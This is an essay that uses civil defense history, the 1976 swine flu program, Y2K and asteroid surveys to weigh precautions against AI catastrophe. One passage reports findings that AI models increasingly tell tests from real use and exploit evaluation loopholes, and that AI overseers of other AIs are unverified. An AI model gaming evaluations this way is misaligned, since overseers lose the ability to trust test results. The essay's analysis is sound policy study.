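# Civil defense history as evidence on preparing for AI catastrophe

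## What civil defense is, and how to judge a precaution that may never be used

Civil defense means non-military measures that protect a population from attack, such as shelters, warning, evacuation and stockpiles. Governments began to discuss it in the 1920s, after aircraft had bombed towns far behind the front in the First World War. Most of the large programs since then prepared for disasters of a kind that had not yet happened. No city had lived through months of mass bombing when Britain made its first air-raid plans, and no two countries have fought a nuclear war. A disaster with no close precedent is a speculative catastrophe. Planners have to estimate its probability and form without past cases to go on.

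Britain set up an Air Raid Precautions committee in 1924 and a full civil defense service in 1935, in which more than 1.9 million people eventually served. The United States created an Office of Civilian Defense in May 1941. After the war, the main fear became nuclear attack. Britain revived its disbanded service in 1949 and stood it down in 1968, during a financial crisis. An American federal program ran from 1951 to 1994. Its most ambitious effort was President Kennedy's attempt to provide shelters across the country against fallout, the radioactive particles that settle after a nuclear explosion, often far downwind. When the Cold War ended, most agencies turned to floods, storms and accidents. Russia's war in Ukraine has since revived civil defense in Europe. Poland plans to spend 102.4 billion zlotys ($26.45 billion) on it from 2027 to 2031, after nearly 34 billion in 2025 and 2026, according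 to Xinhua's *Poland to invest over 26 bln USD in population protection, civil defense* (2026). Warsaw Business Journal's *Poland builds emergency shelters for 28,000* (2026) counted only two shelters that meet the country's legal requirements, besides 52 protective hiding places and 160 temporary shelters. Germany may use underground stations and car parks as shelters, as Euronews' *Deutschland bereitet sich auf Angriffe vor* (2026) reported in December. The European Union wants people to be able to manage on their own for three days, according to Euronews' *72 hours without help* (2026).

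### Why "did it pay off?" is hard to answer

Whether any of these programs paid off is harder to say than it looks, and the difficulty depends on what happened afterwards.

Even where the disaster happened, as in the German bombing of British cities, historians can count only the shelters, the raids and the dead. Judging the precautions requires knowing how many more people would have died without them, which nobody observed. Forecasts from the time can't supply that number because they were far too high. The worst raids of the First World War had caused 121 casualties per ton of bombs, and planners used that figure to predict 9,000 casualties in London in the first two days and 17,500 a week after that. In the Battle of Britain, the toll was roughly half a death per ton. Casualties include the wounded, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but no plausible number of wounded would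 account for the difference. Subtracting the real toll from the forecast would therefore credit the shelters with saving many people who would have survived without them.

No nuclear war followed the shelter building of the 1950s and 1960s. War may never have been likely, or it may have been likely and the world was lucky, or the preparations may have helped to prevent it. The absence of war is also weaker evidence of a low risk than people tend to assume. Suppose one analyst put the chance of war over the life of a program at 1 in 100 and another put it at 1 in 10,000. The first gave peace a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.9999, so peace favors the second estimate by a factor of only 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. Peace is strong evidence only against an estimate that war was close to certain.

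Sometimes a country prepared for one disaster and faced another. Britain expected gas attacks, so it issued gas masks and for years made little progress with shelters, because gas was a reason to keep people above ground, while explosives were a reason to send them below. The raids brought explosives and fire but no gas, so the wrong forecast had delayed useful protection. The Soviet Union built up its Civil Defense Troops for a nuclear war that never came, but they were still useful in 1986 at Chernobyl, where they removed highly radioactive debris by hand after the robots had failed.

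So the outcome alone is a poor test of a precaution. Someone whose house never burns down did not waste money on fire insurance. It is fairer to ask what the planners could have known when they committed the money, and whether the measure would have worked if needed.

A precaution can also have more than one benefit. The obvious one is saving lives in the event itself. It may also deter an attack, but only if the enemy notices the defenses and concludes that an attack would achieve too little. A lesser-known benefit is help in ordinary disasters. *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* (Roberts 2014) points out that the drills and agencies of American civil defense were also used in floods, fires and hurricanes, while historians have mostly looked at where the programs fell short against attack. The article's abstract, titled *The Forgotten Lessons of Civil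 Defense for the Homeland Security Era* (2014), adds that civil defenders trained volunteers, taught fire and flood safety, and engaged the public more than homeland security programs do today.

Measures like these are dual use, meaning they also serve an everyday purpose or help in ordinary disasters. Roberts's correction seems fair, but it can become an excuse. If the benefit of a nuclear program turns out to be flood drills, the program should be compared with what the same money would have bought as flood defense.

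The remaining benefit is knowledge. A telescope survey that finds no asteroid on course for Earth still gives later planners a better estimate of the danger.

### The break-even probability

Some simple arithmetic shows which of these uncertainties matter most. Let C be the cost of a program, L the number of lives it would save if the disaster came, V the value that society places on one life, and p the probability that the disaster comes while the program lasts. The expected benefit is p × L × V. The program is worth its cost when that product exceeds C, which gives a break-even probability of

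p* = C / (L × V)

A hypothetical program that costs $10 billion would save 10 million lives if disaster struck. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives saved (L × V) are worth $100 trillion, so the break-even probability p* is 1 in 10,000 over the life of the program. If the program lasts 40 years, a yearly chance of about 1 in 400,000 is enough to justify it.

| The invented program | Break-even probability |
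|---|---|
| As stated: $10 billion, 10 million lives | 1 in 10,000 |
| The cost doubles | 1 in 5,000 |
| It saves 1 million lives | 1 in 1,000 |
| It saves 100,000 lives | 1 in 100 |
| It saves 1,000 lives | 1 (the disaster must be certain) |

L can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, while costs seldom overrun by that much. L is so uncertain because it is the product of the number of people in danger, the share who reach protection in time, the share of those for whom the protection works, and the share of those who then survive the aftermath. With 100 million people in danger and shares of 50%, 40% and 50%, L is 10 million, as in the example. If each share were half as large, which nobody could rule out in advance for an untried measure, L would be 1.25 million. The break-even probability would then rise eightfold, to 1 in 1,250, whereas doubling the budget would only double it.

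Side effects can matter even more. Suppose a program would reduce the deaths in a disaster from 100 million to 90 million but would also make the disaster more likely, perhaps because a rival sees it as preparation for war. If the probability rises from 9 in 1,000 to more than 10 in 1,000, the program increases expected deaths. (At exactly 10 in 1,000, expected deaths are 900,000 with or without it.) If the program instead deterred the rival and made the disaster a tenth less likely, that effect alone would save as many lives in expectation as the shelters would. Critics of civil defense have long argued that protection does raise the risk of war, and information about a program's spending can't resolve that objection.

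We can also use the formula in reverse, to work out how many lives a given budget must save to break even. Poland's two spending plans total about $35 billion, by Xinhua's figures. At $10 million per life, they break even if they save about 3,500 lives in expectation. With a 1-in-100 chance of war, they would have to save 350,000 lives if it happened. The more the rescue equipment, stockpiles and secure water supplies also help in peacetime, the smaller the required number.

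A measure that clears the break-even line may still not be the best choice, since another may save more lives for the same money. A worse problem arises when L is very large, because the break-even probability is then so small that nobody can say whether the real one is above it. No method reliably tells 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 for an event without precedent, so almost any scheme that promises a large enough L would pass. This is one more reason to scrutinize L, since we can at least partly test whether a measure would work but mostly can't test estimates of the probability of a war that has never happened.

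Applied to a particular program, the problem breaks down into seven questions, most of which are in the end questions about L:

1. Did the planners know enough before they committed the money? Early spending buys time, and it can also lock in the wrong remedy.
2. Does the measure work against the threat as it will be when the measure is ready? In 1954 the city council of Coventry announced that it would disband its civil defense committee, because the councillors believed that hydrogen bombs had made recovery from a nuclear attack impossible.
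3. Has it worked in use? A calculation or a drill is weaker evidence than a raid or an outbreak.
4. Does its funding outlast the fear? Money tends to arrive after a scare, and the disaster may be decades away.
5. Does anyone maintain it? An expired vaccine still counts as a dose in the inventory.
6. Will people use it? An empty shelter saves nobody.
7. Can a rival cancel it cheaply, or feel threatened by it?

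### The same questions for artificial intelligence

Governments and AI companies now face decisions of this kind about three dangers. One is a biological attack in which AI helps the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes systems that can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

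Another danger is cyberattack, because AI systems can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) reports that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

The third is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The Safety Report, whose evidence stops before December 2025, concluded that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. By July, the Singapore Consensus was describing AI behavior that undermines control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning.

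AI resilience is the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm caused by AI systems or by people using them. The Safety Report (Bengio et al.) uses these four verbs to classify specific measures. Against a biological attack, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences (resist), health services can detect an outbreak early and trace contacts (absorb), stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics can speed the response (recover), and governments can strengthen international rules on biosecurity (adapt). The corresponding measures against a cyberattack are multi-factor authentication, divided networks, offline backups and incident reporting.

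Little on that list is new, and the paper notes that its examples draw on precedents from risks that did not involve AI. Its table of measures has rows for biological and chemical attack, for cyberattack, and for synthetic media and manipulation, but none for loss of control. The nearest entry, under general measures, is to keep humans in the loop so that critical functions continue when an AI system fails.

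Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to a cyber incident are fairly mature, but tools that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures, there is little concrete evidence that they work in an AI context, so L in the formula is close to unknown. L also depends on factors outside the measure itself. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flight delays continued because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

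Funding is also uneven. Microsoft and OpenAI put $2 million into a Societal Resilience Fund, and the UK AI Security Institute offered seed grants worth up to £4 million in total. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is much larger, but AI resilience is only one of the causes it covers. For comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The Safety Report gives a familiar economic explanation: nobody has much reason to pay for resilience, because its benefits are spread over everybody and AI developers bear only part of the harm from the risks they create.

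The Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" about timing. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Planners in the 1930s would have recognized the problem. The report also raises a version of the worry about rivals, since a tool that finds software flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker, and research meant to protect people may end up helping those who want to harm them.

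The Singapore Consensus makes societal resilience a fourth pillar of AI safety research, beside risk assessment, safe development and control, because, Bengio and colleagues argue, incidents keep getting past prevention. They cite Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues' *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for the view that the work has to cross disciplines, with companies and governments acting at the same time. They concede that it is hard to prepare for unknown kinds of incidents, and that resilience improves with repeated trial but offers few chances for it. They propose treating present harms as practice, beginning with the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. AI planners have an advantage here over nuclear civil defense planners, who had no small cases to learn from.

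The comparison with nuclear war is weaker in other respects, and the largest difference is probably the pace of change. Nine years passed between the first atomic bombs and Coventry's decision that its civil defense was obsolete, whereas AI capabilities change within months. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. On that estimate, a defender who first sees a dangerous ability in a closed model has at most about a year before an open-weight model has a similar one, and nobody can recall that model once it is released. Few of the measures that civil defense relied on were ready in that time.

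Private firms create the danger from AI, whereas states built the nuclear arsenals. Companies use their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight, and they have commercial reasons to keep their findings private. A government that wants to estimate the threat therefore depends on competing firms for information. Deterrence also looks weaker, because the Cold War had a few identifiable enemies who studied each other's defenses, while a lone attacker with a downloaded model may not study them at all.

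If people lose control of an AI, the AI itself may be the adversary. A bomb explodes on a test range much as it would over a city, but Bengio and colleagues found that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Good behavior in a drill is therefore weak evidence about behavior outside it. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and according to the Singapore Consensus, nobody has yet verified that the overseers themselves are aligned with human intentions.

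## Acting before the threat is understood: swine flu, the year 2000 software fault and asteroids

Some forecasts of speculative catastrophes will be wrong, and how much harm a wrong one does depends largely on whether planners can change course when better evidence arrives. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole country because of one swine flu outbreak at an army camp, and it had no procedure for revising the plan. In the late 1990s, companies and governments repaired the year 2000 software fault. They knew its exact cause and date but could only guess at the consequences. Astronomers who look for dangerous asteroids have spent much less, mostly on gathering information.

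### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January 1976 thousands of recruits arrived at Fort Dix, an army training center in New Jersey, and respiratory illness spread through the barracks. The state laboratory found a strain of influenza already common that winter and a virus it could not identify. In mid-February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified the second virus as swine flu. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, count 13 patients, one of whom died, and estimate from blood tests that about 230 recruits caught the virus. The last known patient entered the hospital on February 9. Health officials searched into March but never isolated the virus outside the base.

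Such a small outbreak caused alarm because the virus was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and because people under 50 had no antibodies against it. Many specialists also wrongly believed that influenza pandemics came every ten or eleven years, so they thought the next one was nearly due. Dowdle, who had headed the CDC laboratory in 1976, points out in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that the recognized pandemics after 1890 followed gaps of 28, 39 and 11 years.

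In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the decision for Joseph Califano, the health secretary who inherited the program. On March 10 the CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met to consider the evidence. Most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they never compared their numbers. One of them, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

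Three days later David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memorandum that presented the choice as "go or no go", with two weeks to decide. Only the decision to manufacture the vaccine had to be made that quickly. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that drug companies had just finished making the next winter's vaccine and would normally have slaughtered the roosters that fertilized the eggs in which it grew. After that, they could not have resumed production for several months. Sencer applied the same deadline to the decision to vaccinate 213 million people within three months.

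The estimate became more certain as it moved up through the government. In his memorandum, Sencer turned the committee's private odds into a "strong possibility". David Mathews, the health secretary, asked an official for the probability and was told it was unknown. He then wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Some committee members may have had separate odds for whether the virus would spread and whether it would be severe. If each was 2% and the two were independent, the chance of another pandemic like 1918's was 1 in 2,500. President Ford announced the program in late March, and Congress appropriated $135 million.

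The evidence for a pandemic was already weakening. When the World Health Organization's consultants met on April 7, nobody had found the virus spreading further anywhere. Dowdle describes a structured poll of 15 experts in April and May, who put the chance of further outbreaks at 10% and expected any epidemic to resemble the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. A much later review, *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza*, reports an estimate that each infected person at Fort Dix passed the virus to about 1.2 others. An outbreak dies out when that number is below 1, and 1.2 is low for crowded barracks.

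None of this reached President Ford in a form he could use. On July 19 he asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg observe that a numerical estimate can be lowered, for example from 10% to 5%, but a probability described only as "unknown" can't be.

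Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government the target of any lawsuits, and vaccination did not start until October 1. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. Then doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and sometimes kills. Officials suspended the program on December 16 and never resumed mass vaccination, and the pandemic did not come. Early estimates put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 for vaccinated people, eleven times the risk for everyone else, and the risk of dying from it at 1 in 2 million. CDC's *Historical Vaccine Concerns* gives a similar figure for the syndrome, about one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated. At these rates, vaccinating 40 million people would have caused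 roughly 400 additional cases and perhaps 20 deaths.

Neustadt and Fineberg identify seven problems. Specialists were overconfident in theories built on little evidence. Several had agendas of their own, such as showing the country the value of preventive medicine, and health professionals were too eager to make their political superiors do the right thing. Officials decided more than they had to, and they did not describe the uncertainties in a way that would have let anyone reconsider. They asked too few questions about the scientific reasoning and whether the plan could be carried out, and they neglected the press and the long-term credibility of their agencies.

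The premature commitment and the lack of any basis for reconsidering are probably the most instructive of these faults for other precautions. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have separated making the vaccine from giving it. Officials could have made injections conditional on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. In *The Swine Flu Program*, Ahart (1977), testifying for Congress's auditors, likewise recommended fixed points for formal reevaluation whenever a decision rests on very limited data. Sencer objected that officials had reviewed the program in June, July and December. But the July review consisted of the exchange between Ford and Cooper, and nobody had written down in March what evidence would count against continuing.

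The officials' case for vaccinating early was stronger than the program's reputation suggests. Sencer and Millar say that health officials feared a vaccination campaign would be unable to keep up with the virus if it began only after the virus had spread. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, while air travelers could carry influenza across the country in days. A spring without widespread outbreaks also gave little reassurance, because in 1918 months passed between the first outbreak at an army base and the widespread outbreaks. Edwin Kilbourne, the committee's most prominent believer in an imminent pandemic, still defended immediate vaccination over stockpiling decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

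On the later figures, vaccinating 213 million people at a death risk of 1 in 2 million would kill about 107. A government that stored the vaccine and waited would avoid those deaths if no pandemic came, but some people would die because of the delay if one did. In a pandemic, people would take the vaccine under either policy, so its side effects don't affect the comparison. If p is the chance of a pandemic, waiting saves more lives only if the delay would cause fewer than 107 × (1 − p) / p deaths.

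| Chance of a pandemic | Deaths from delay at which waiting and acting are equal |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 430 |
| 10% | about 960 |
| 2% | about 5,200 |
| 0.1% | about 106,000 |

If the chance of a pandemic was 10%, immediate vaccination looks defensible, since a few weeks' delay in a pandemic like that of 1957 could easily have caused a thousand deaths. It looks indefensible if the chance was 1 in 1,000. Most specialists sensed that the odds were dropping week by week, so the right decision may well have changed between March and October, and the government had no way of noticing. Nobody knew the Guillain-Barré risk in March, and that was a reason for Alexander's caution about injecting 200 million people.

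Waiting would not have saved much money, because $100 million of Sencer's $134 million budget was for the vaccine itself, which the government would have had to buy in any case. It would have prevented the cases of paralysis and preserved a good deal of public trust. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to start injections based on the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate, and that a program announced by a president is harder to stop. Their claim that the CDC had played down the 1918 pandemic is less convincing, because its death toll was the second fact in Sencer's memorandum.

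### The year 2000 fault

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was much better understood. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits. A program that worked out the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 in 1999 and get 34. A year later it would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65. Some systems would stop, and others would keep running but produce wrong results, which they might pass to other computers.

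Everyone knew the date on which the year 2000 fault would take effect. Engineers could set a test system's clock forward to see what would happen, repair the code and run the test again. Nobody could do anything similar for a pandemic. But people were still unsure how many systems contained the fault and whether failures would spread through power grids, telephone networks and banks.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on Y2K at $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body set up under the United Nations with World Bank money, estimated that private organizations worldwide had spent $200 billion. January 1, 2000 passed with only minor trouble. Both bodies concluded that the repairs had averted a crisis, though both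 had taken part in the effort they were judging.

Countries that spent little on the year 2000 fault did about as well as those that spent heavily. The Center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and the Senate committee was somewhat surprised by how little went wrong abroad. Similarly, 1.5 million American small businesses made no repairs, by one estimate, yet on the first working day of 2000 the federal Small Business Administration received only about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the normal number.

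Low spending did not always mean few repairs. In 1996 experts expected repairs to cost $1 to $2 per line of code, rising to more than $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut the cost to a few cents. Late starters also learned from the early ones which equipment they could ignore. Many countries set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem, and others ran their systems by hand for a while. Small firms mostly used standard software that the manufacturers had already corrected. All of these groups benefited from some fix or workaround, so the comparison can show that some of the early spending was unnecessary, but not that everyone could safely have done nothing.

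Some problems also went unreported. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 32 countries told the Center they had no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reported that Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, attributed the silence to embarrassment.

The faults that did occur show what unrepaired code could do. Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, emergency telephone lines had problems in several places, the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage, and an American spy satellite system lost some of its capacity. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. That error went on for months because the system kept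 running and its output looked plausible.

Each reading is right about a different part of the problem. Date errors in business and government software were common and worth fixing. The more frightening forecasts, about the small chips embedded in equipment in power stations, elevators and factories, were badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of these chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

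A better estimate would have been cheap to get. If 2% of chips had been faulty, a random sample of 300 would have had only about a 1 in 400 chance of containing no faulty ones (0.98^300 ≈ 0.0023). Chips differ a great deal, so engineers would have needed a sample for each important type, but even several hundred such samples would have cost little compared with $100 billion. The better estimate arrived a few weeks before the deadline, too late to save much money.

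### Asteroids

Spending on asteroid surveys buys almost nothing but information. A telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in a night, and software picks out the points of light that move against the stars. Astronomers use further observations over days and weeks to determine the orbit, and can then usually calculate whether the object could hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

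In 1998 NASA, the American space agency, committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometer across, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. Astronomers reached that goal by about 2011 and have now found more than 95%. None of the asteroids they have found is on course to hit the Earth within a century. If asteroids of this size strike once in 500,000 years on average, ruling out 95% of them lowers the estimated rate to once in 10 million years. The search lowers the estimate without moving any asteroids, by replacing an average for the whole population with knowledge of particular objects. It would have raised the estimate just as sharply if one of those objects had been on a collision course. Around 2010 the United States was spending only about $4 million a year on the search.

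The catalogue is much less complete for smaller objects. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the asteroids at least 140 meters across by 2020, and astronomers have so far found slightly less than half of an estimated 25,000. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to look for the rest, at a cost of about $1.2 billion. Most objects smaller than 140 meters remain unknown. No one had detected the asteroid, about 20 meters across, that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass.

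NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft, which weighed under 600 kilograms, struck Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 meters across that orbits a larger one. NASA had defined success as changing the time Dimorphos took to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds. The impact shortened the orbit from 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes, largely because debris flying off the surface added to the push. The mission cost about $325 million. One test on a loosely packed asteroid doesn't establish how a solid one would respond, but it did measure the defense's effect on a real asteroid, whereas most Cold War civil defense programs had only calculations of how well they would work.

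Deflection also depends on early discovery. A push that changes an asteroid's speed by one centimeter per second moves it about 3,200 kilometers in ten years, roughly half the radius of the Earth, but only about 320 kilometers in one year. (This ignores the effects of the orbit, which usually increase the distance.)

The estimated risk from the asteroid 2024 YR4 rose before it fell as new information came in. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid in December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 meters across, big enough to wreck a city, and had a small chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032. NASA's estimate of that chance passed 1% in late January 2025 and reached 3.1% on February 18, then fell to 0.004% by February 24.

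The probability rose because new observations had narrowed the range of the asteroid's possible positions, not because the danger was growing or someone had made a mistake. If the possible positions on that date form a line 1.3 million kilometers long, with every point equally likely, the Earth covers 1% of it, because the Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometers and the Earth is still on it, the Earth covers 3.1%. If further observations shorten the line enough to exclude the Earth, the probability drops to near zero. A harmless asteroid will therefore often look more dangerous shortly before astronomers can rule out an impact.

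Space agencies had agreed beforehand that a 1% chance of impact would trigger a formal warning. The warning led to more observations, including some with the James Webb Space Telescope, but did not commit anyone to a launch. The swine flu program had no decision point like this.

### When waiting costs too much

YR4 could easily have been a harder case. It was moving away from the Earth, and within months it would be too faint to observe until 2028. If the estimated chance of impact had still been 3% then, governments would have had to wait three years for a better estimate, leaving only four years before the possible impact. It would have made sense to start designing a spacecraft at once and decide in 2028 whether to launch it. The design work would have cost a small part of the full price and kept a launch possible.

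The same approach would have suited the swine flu program. Ordering eggs in March was urgent, cheap and easy to regret without much harm. Injecting people was neither urgent in March nor reversible. The officials' fear of a fast-moving virus was reasonable, but it was mainly an argument for shortening the response by bottling the vaccine, shipping it to the states and rehearsing the clinics. Some of the program's leading skeptics later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. If that was too slow, officials could have set a more sensitive trigger. (Vaccine in storage has troubles of its own, as later pandemic stockpiles showed.)

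A useful decision point specifies the evidence, the date and the alternative course. For swine flu, it might have been a plan to store the vaccine if no second outbreak had occurred anywhere by September 1. Experts may resist this because it exposes their reasoning, and Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. *Reflections* therefore suggests asking experts a question they can answer without a number, which is what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead.

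Waiting is a poor policy when acting takes longer than the warning lasts. A bank that began its year 2000 repairs in December 1999 had no time for a second attempt, even though the tools had become cheaper. The same is true when no new evidence will arrive before the disaster itself. Only bombing could correct the British forecasts of air-raid deaths, for example. Nor can everyone wait, because the organizations that started their year 2000 repairs late did well partly by using tools and test results that early starters had paid for.

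Open-weight AI models catch up with the leading closed models in a year or less, which is probably too little time to build a vaccine factory or replace vulnerable software in a power grid. Governments can still do the slow, harmless parts of this work now, such as design, testing and training, and name in advance the findings that would justify the expensive or irreversible parts.

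## What shelters and evacuation could have done in a nuclear war

Planners could only calculate how many people civil defense would save in a nuclear war, with good evidence for part of the calculation. Hiroshima, Nagasaki and later weapons tests had shown what an explosion does to buildings and bodies at a given distance, and fallout radiation fades according to a simple rule. Planners had to guess how much warning people would get, how far they would travel, whether they would dig shelters, and what the attacker would aim at. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the Senate, collected the main estimates. For a large American attack on the Soviet Union, they ranged from about 5 million to 100 million deaths.

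### Blast, heat and fallout

A nuclear explosion over a city kills first through heat and blast. A flash of heat burns exposed skin and starts fires. The blast is a wave of compressed air, which engineers measure by the rise in pressure above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi). The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), which has the same title as OTA's study, gives distances for a one-megaton bomb (equal to a million tons of TNT) exploding in the air above the White House.

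| Distance from the explosion | Effect |
|---|---|
| 2.4 km | 20 psi destroys reinforced concrete office buildings, and most people die |
| 4.7 km | 10 psi destroys other large concrete buildings |
| 6.8 km | 5 psi destroys brick and wooden houses |
| 7.9 km | Clothing and household materials catch fire |
| 10 km | Exposed skin suffers third-degree burns |
| 13.7 km | Houses need extensive repairs but remain usable |

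Fallout forms mostly when a bomb explodes close enough to the ground for the fireball to touch it. The rising cloud sweeps up thousands of tons of dirt, which mixes with the radioactive products of the explosion and comes down over a long strip of land downwind. People outside the range of the blast would have from 30 minutes to more than a day before the fallout reached them. A bomb that explodes high in the air produces little local fallout, but its blast and heat do damage over a wider area.

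The death toll depends heavily on the height at which the weapons explode, which the attacker chooses. The Defense Department estimated in 1977 that a large Soviet attack would kill 155 to 165 million unprotected Americans if every weapon exploded at ground level. A year later, according to OTA, the department's civil defense agency estimated 122 million deaths from a similar attack with only half the weapons exploding at ground level.

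The main danger from fallout is gamma radiation, which passes through ordinary walls. Heavy material and distance both weaken it. A shelter's protection factor is the dose a person would receive in the open divided by the dose inside. A wooden house has a factor of 2 or 3 and a basement about 10.

Time also helps, because the dose rate falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly:

R(t) = R₁ × t^−1.2

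Here t is the number of hours since the explosion and R₁ is the dose rate at one hour. Each sevenfold increase in time cuts the dose rate to about a tenth, since 7^1.2 is about 10. *Radiological Dose Assessments*, from SCOPE, an international scientific committee on the environment, treats this as a fair approximation for the first six months.

Suppose the rate one hour after the explosion is 1,000 roentgens an hour. It will be about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. Adding up the dose from the first hour to hour T gives

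D = 5 × R₁ × (1 − T^−0.2)

A person in the open for two weeks (336 hours) would receive about 3,400 roentgens, given that 336^−0.2 is about 0.31. A protection factor of 40 would reduce that to about 86 roentgens.

Doses to the body are usually given in rem. FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* treats one roentgen of gamma radiation from fallout as roughly one rem. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) estimates that a dose of 450 rem kills half of those exposed. At 200 rem, half become too ill to function. People can absorb up to 100 rem without serious illness, though their risk of cancer rises.

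| Place | Protection factor | Dose over two weeks (roentgens) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 1 | 3,400 | Death |
| Wooden house | 3 | 1,100 | Death |
| Basement | 10 | 340 | Severe illness, many deaths |
| Good fallout shelter | 40 | 86 | No serious illness at first |
| Near-perfect shelter | 500 | 7 | Little harm |

In this example, a fairly modest shelter turns certain death into probable survival, provided that people reach it quickly and stay there. Nearly half of the two-week dose arrives in the first six hours. Someone who was outside from two to three hours after the explosion would receive about 340 roentgens in that hour, four times as much as from two weeks inside.

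Two weeks in a shelter might not be long enough, either. A person who came out then and stayed outdoors would receive another 100 roentgens in less than six days. ACDA calculated that after a large war, 30% of the urban area would still be too radioactive even for people who had near-perfect shelters, never went out in the first month, and spent a quarter of the second in ordinary buildings. If they went outside for 2% of the first month, or about half an hour a day, the share would rise to 60%.

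### What each kind of shelter can stop

A fallout shelter needs thick walls or earth, plus enough food, water and medicine for a long stay. It gives little protection near an explosion, because the building above it collapses or burns. A blast shelter must also withstand the pressure wave. OTA applies the term to any shelter that can withstand about 10 psi, since 5 to 10 psi destroys most structures in a city. It considers 40 to 50 psi reasonably attainable.

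Shelters that strong would greatly shrink the area where a single bomb kills. A bomb exploded at the height that flattens the most buildings produces more than 40 to 50 psi almost nowhere. To break the shelters, an attacker has to explode the bomb lower, which spares some of the buildings farther out. By ACDA's figures, a one-megaton bomb exploded on the ground produces more than 50 psi out to almost 1.6 kilometers. The same bomb exploded in the air destroys brick houses out to 6.8 kilometers, an area about 18 times as large.

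That advantage disappears when the attacker uses many bombs on one city. In ACDA's simulation of an American retaliatory attack, about 60 warheads fell inside Moscow's city limits. Blast pressure exceeded 100 psi throughout the city center, and radiation reached 30,000 rem in places, so even a shelter with a protection factor of 100 would have let in 300 rem.

Blast shelters also have to keep their occupants alive after the explosion. In a crowded, sealed room, the temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide rise, and this alone can eventually kill. A large fire overhead may fill the shelter with carbon monoxide or draw out its oxygen, and in the Second World War the rubble left by firestorms sometimes stayed intolerably hot for days. OTA gives the example of a subway station without water or ventilation, which makes a good blast shelter but a poor fallout shelter. People can escape fallout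 by staying inside, but they may have to leave to escape a fire.

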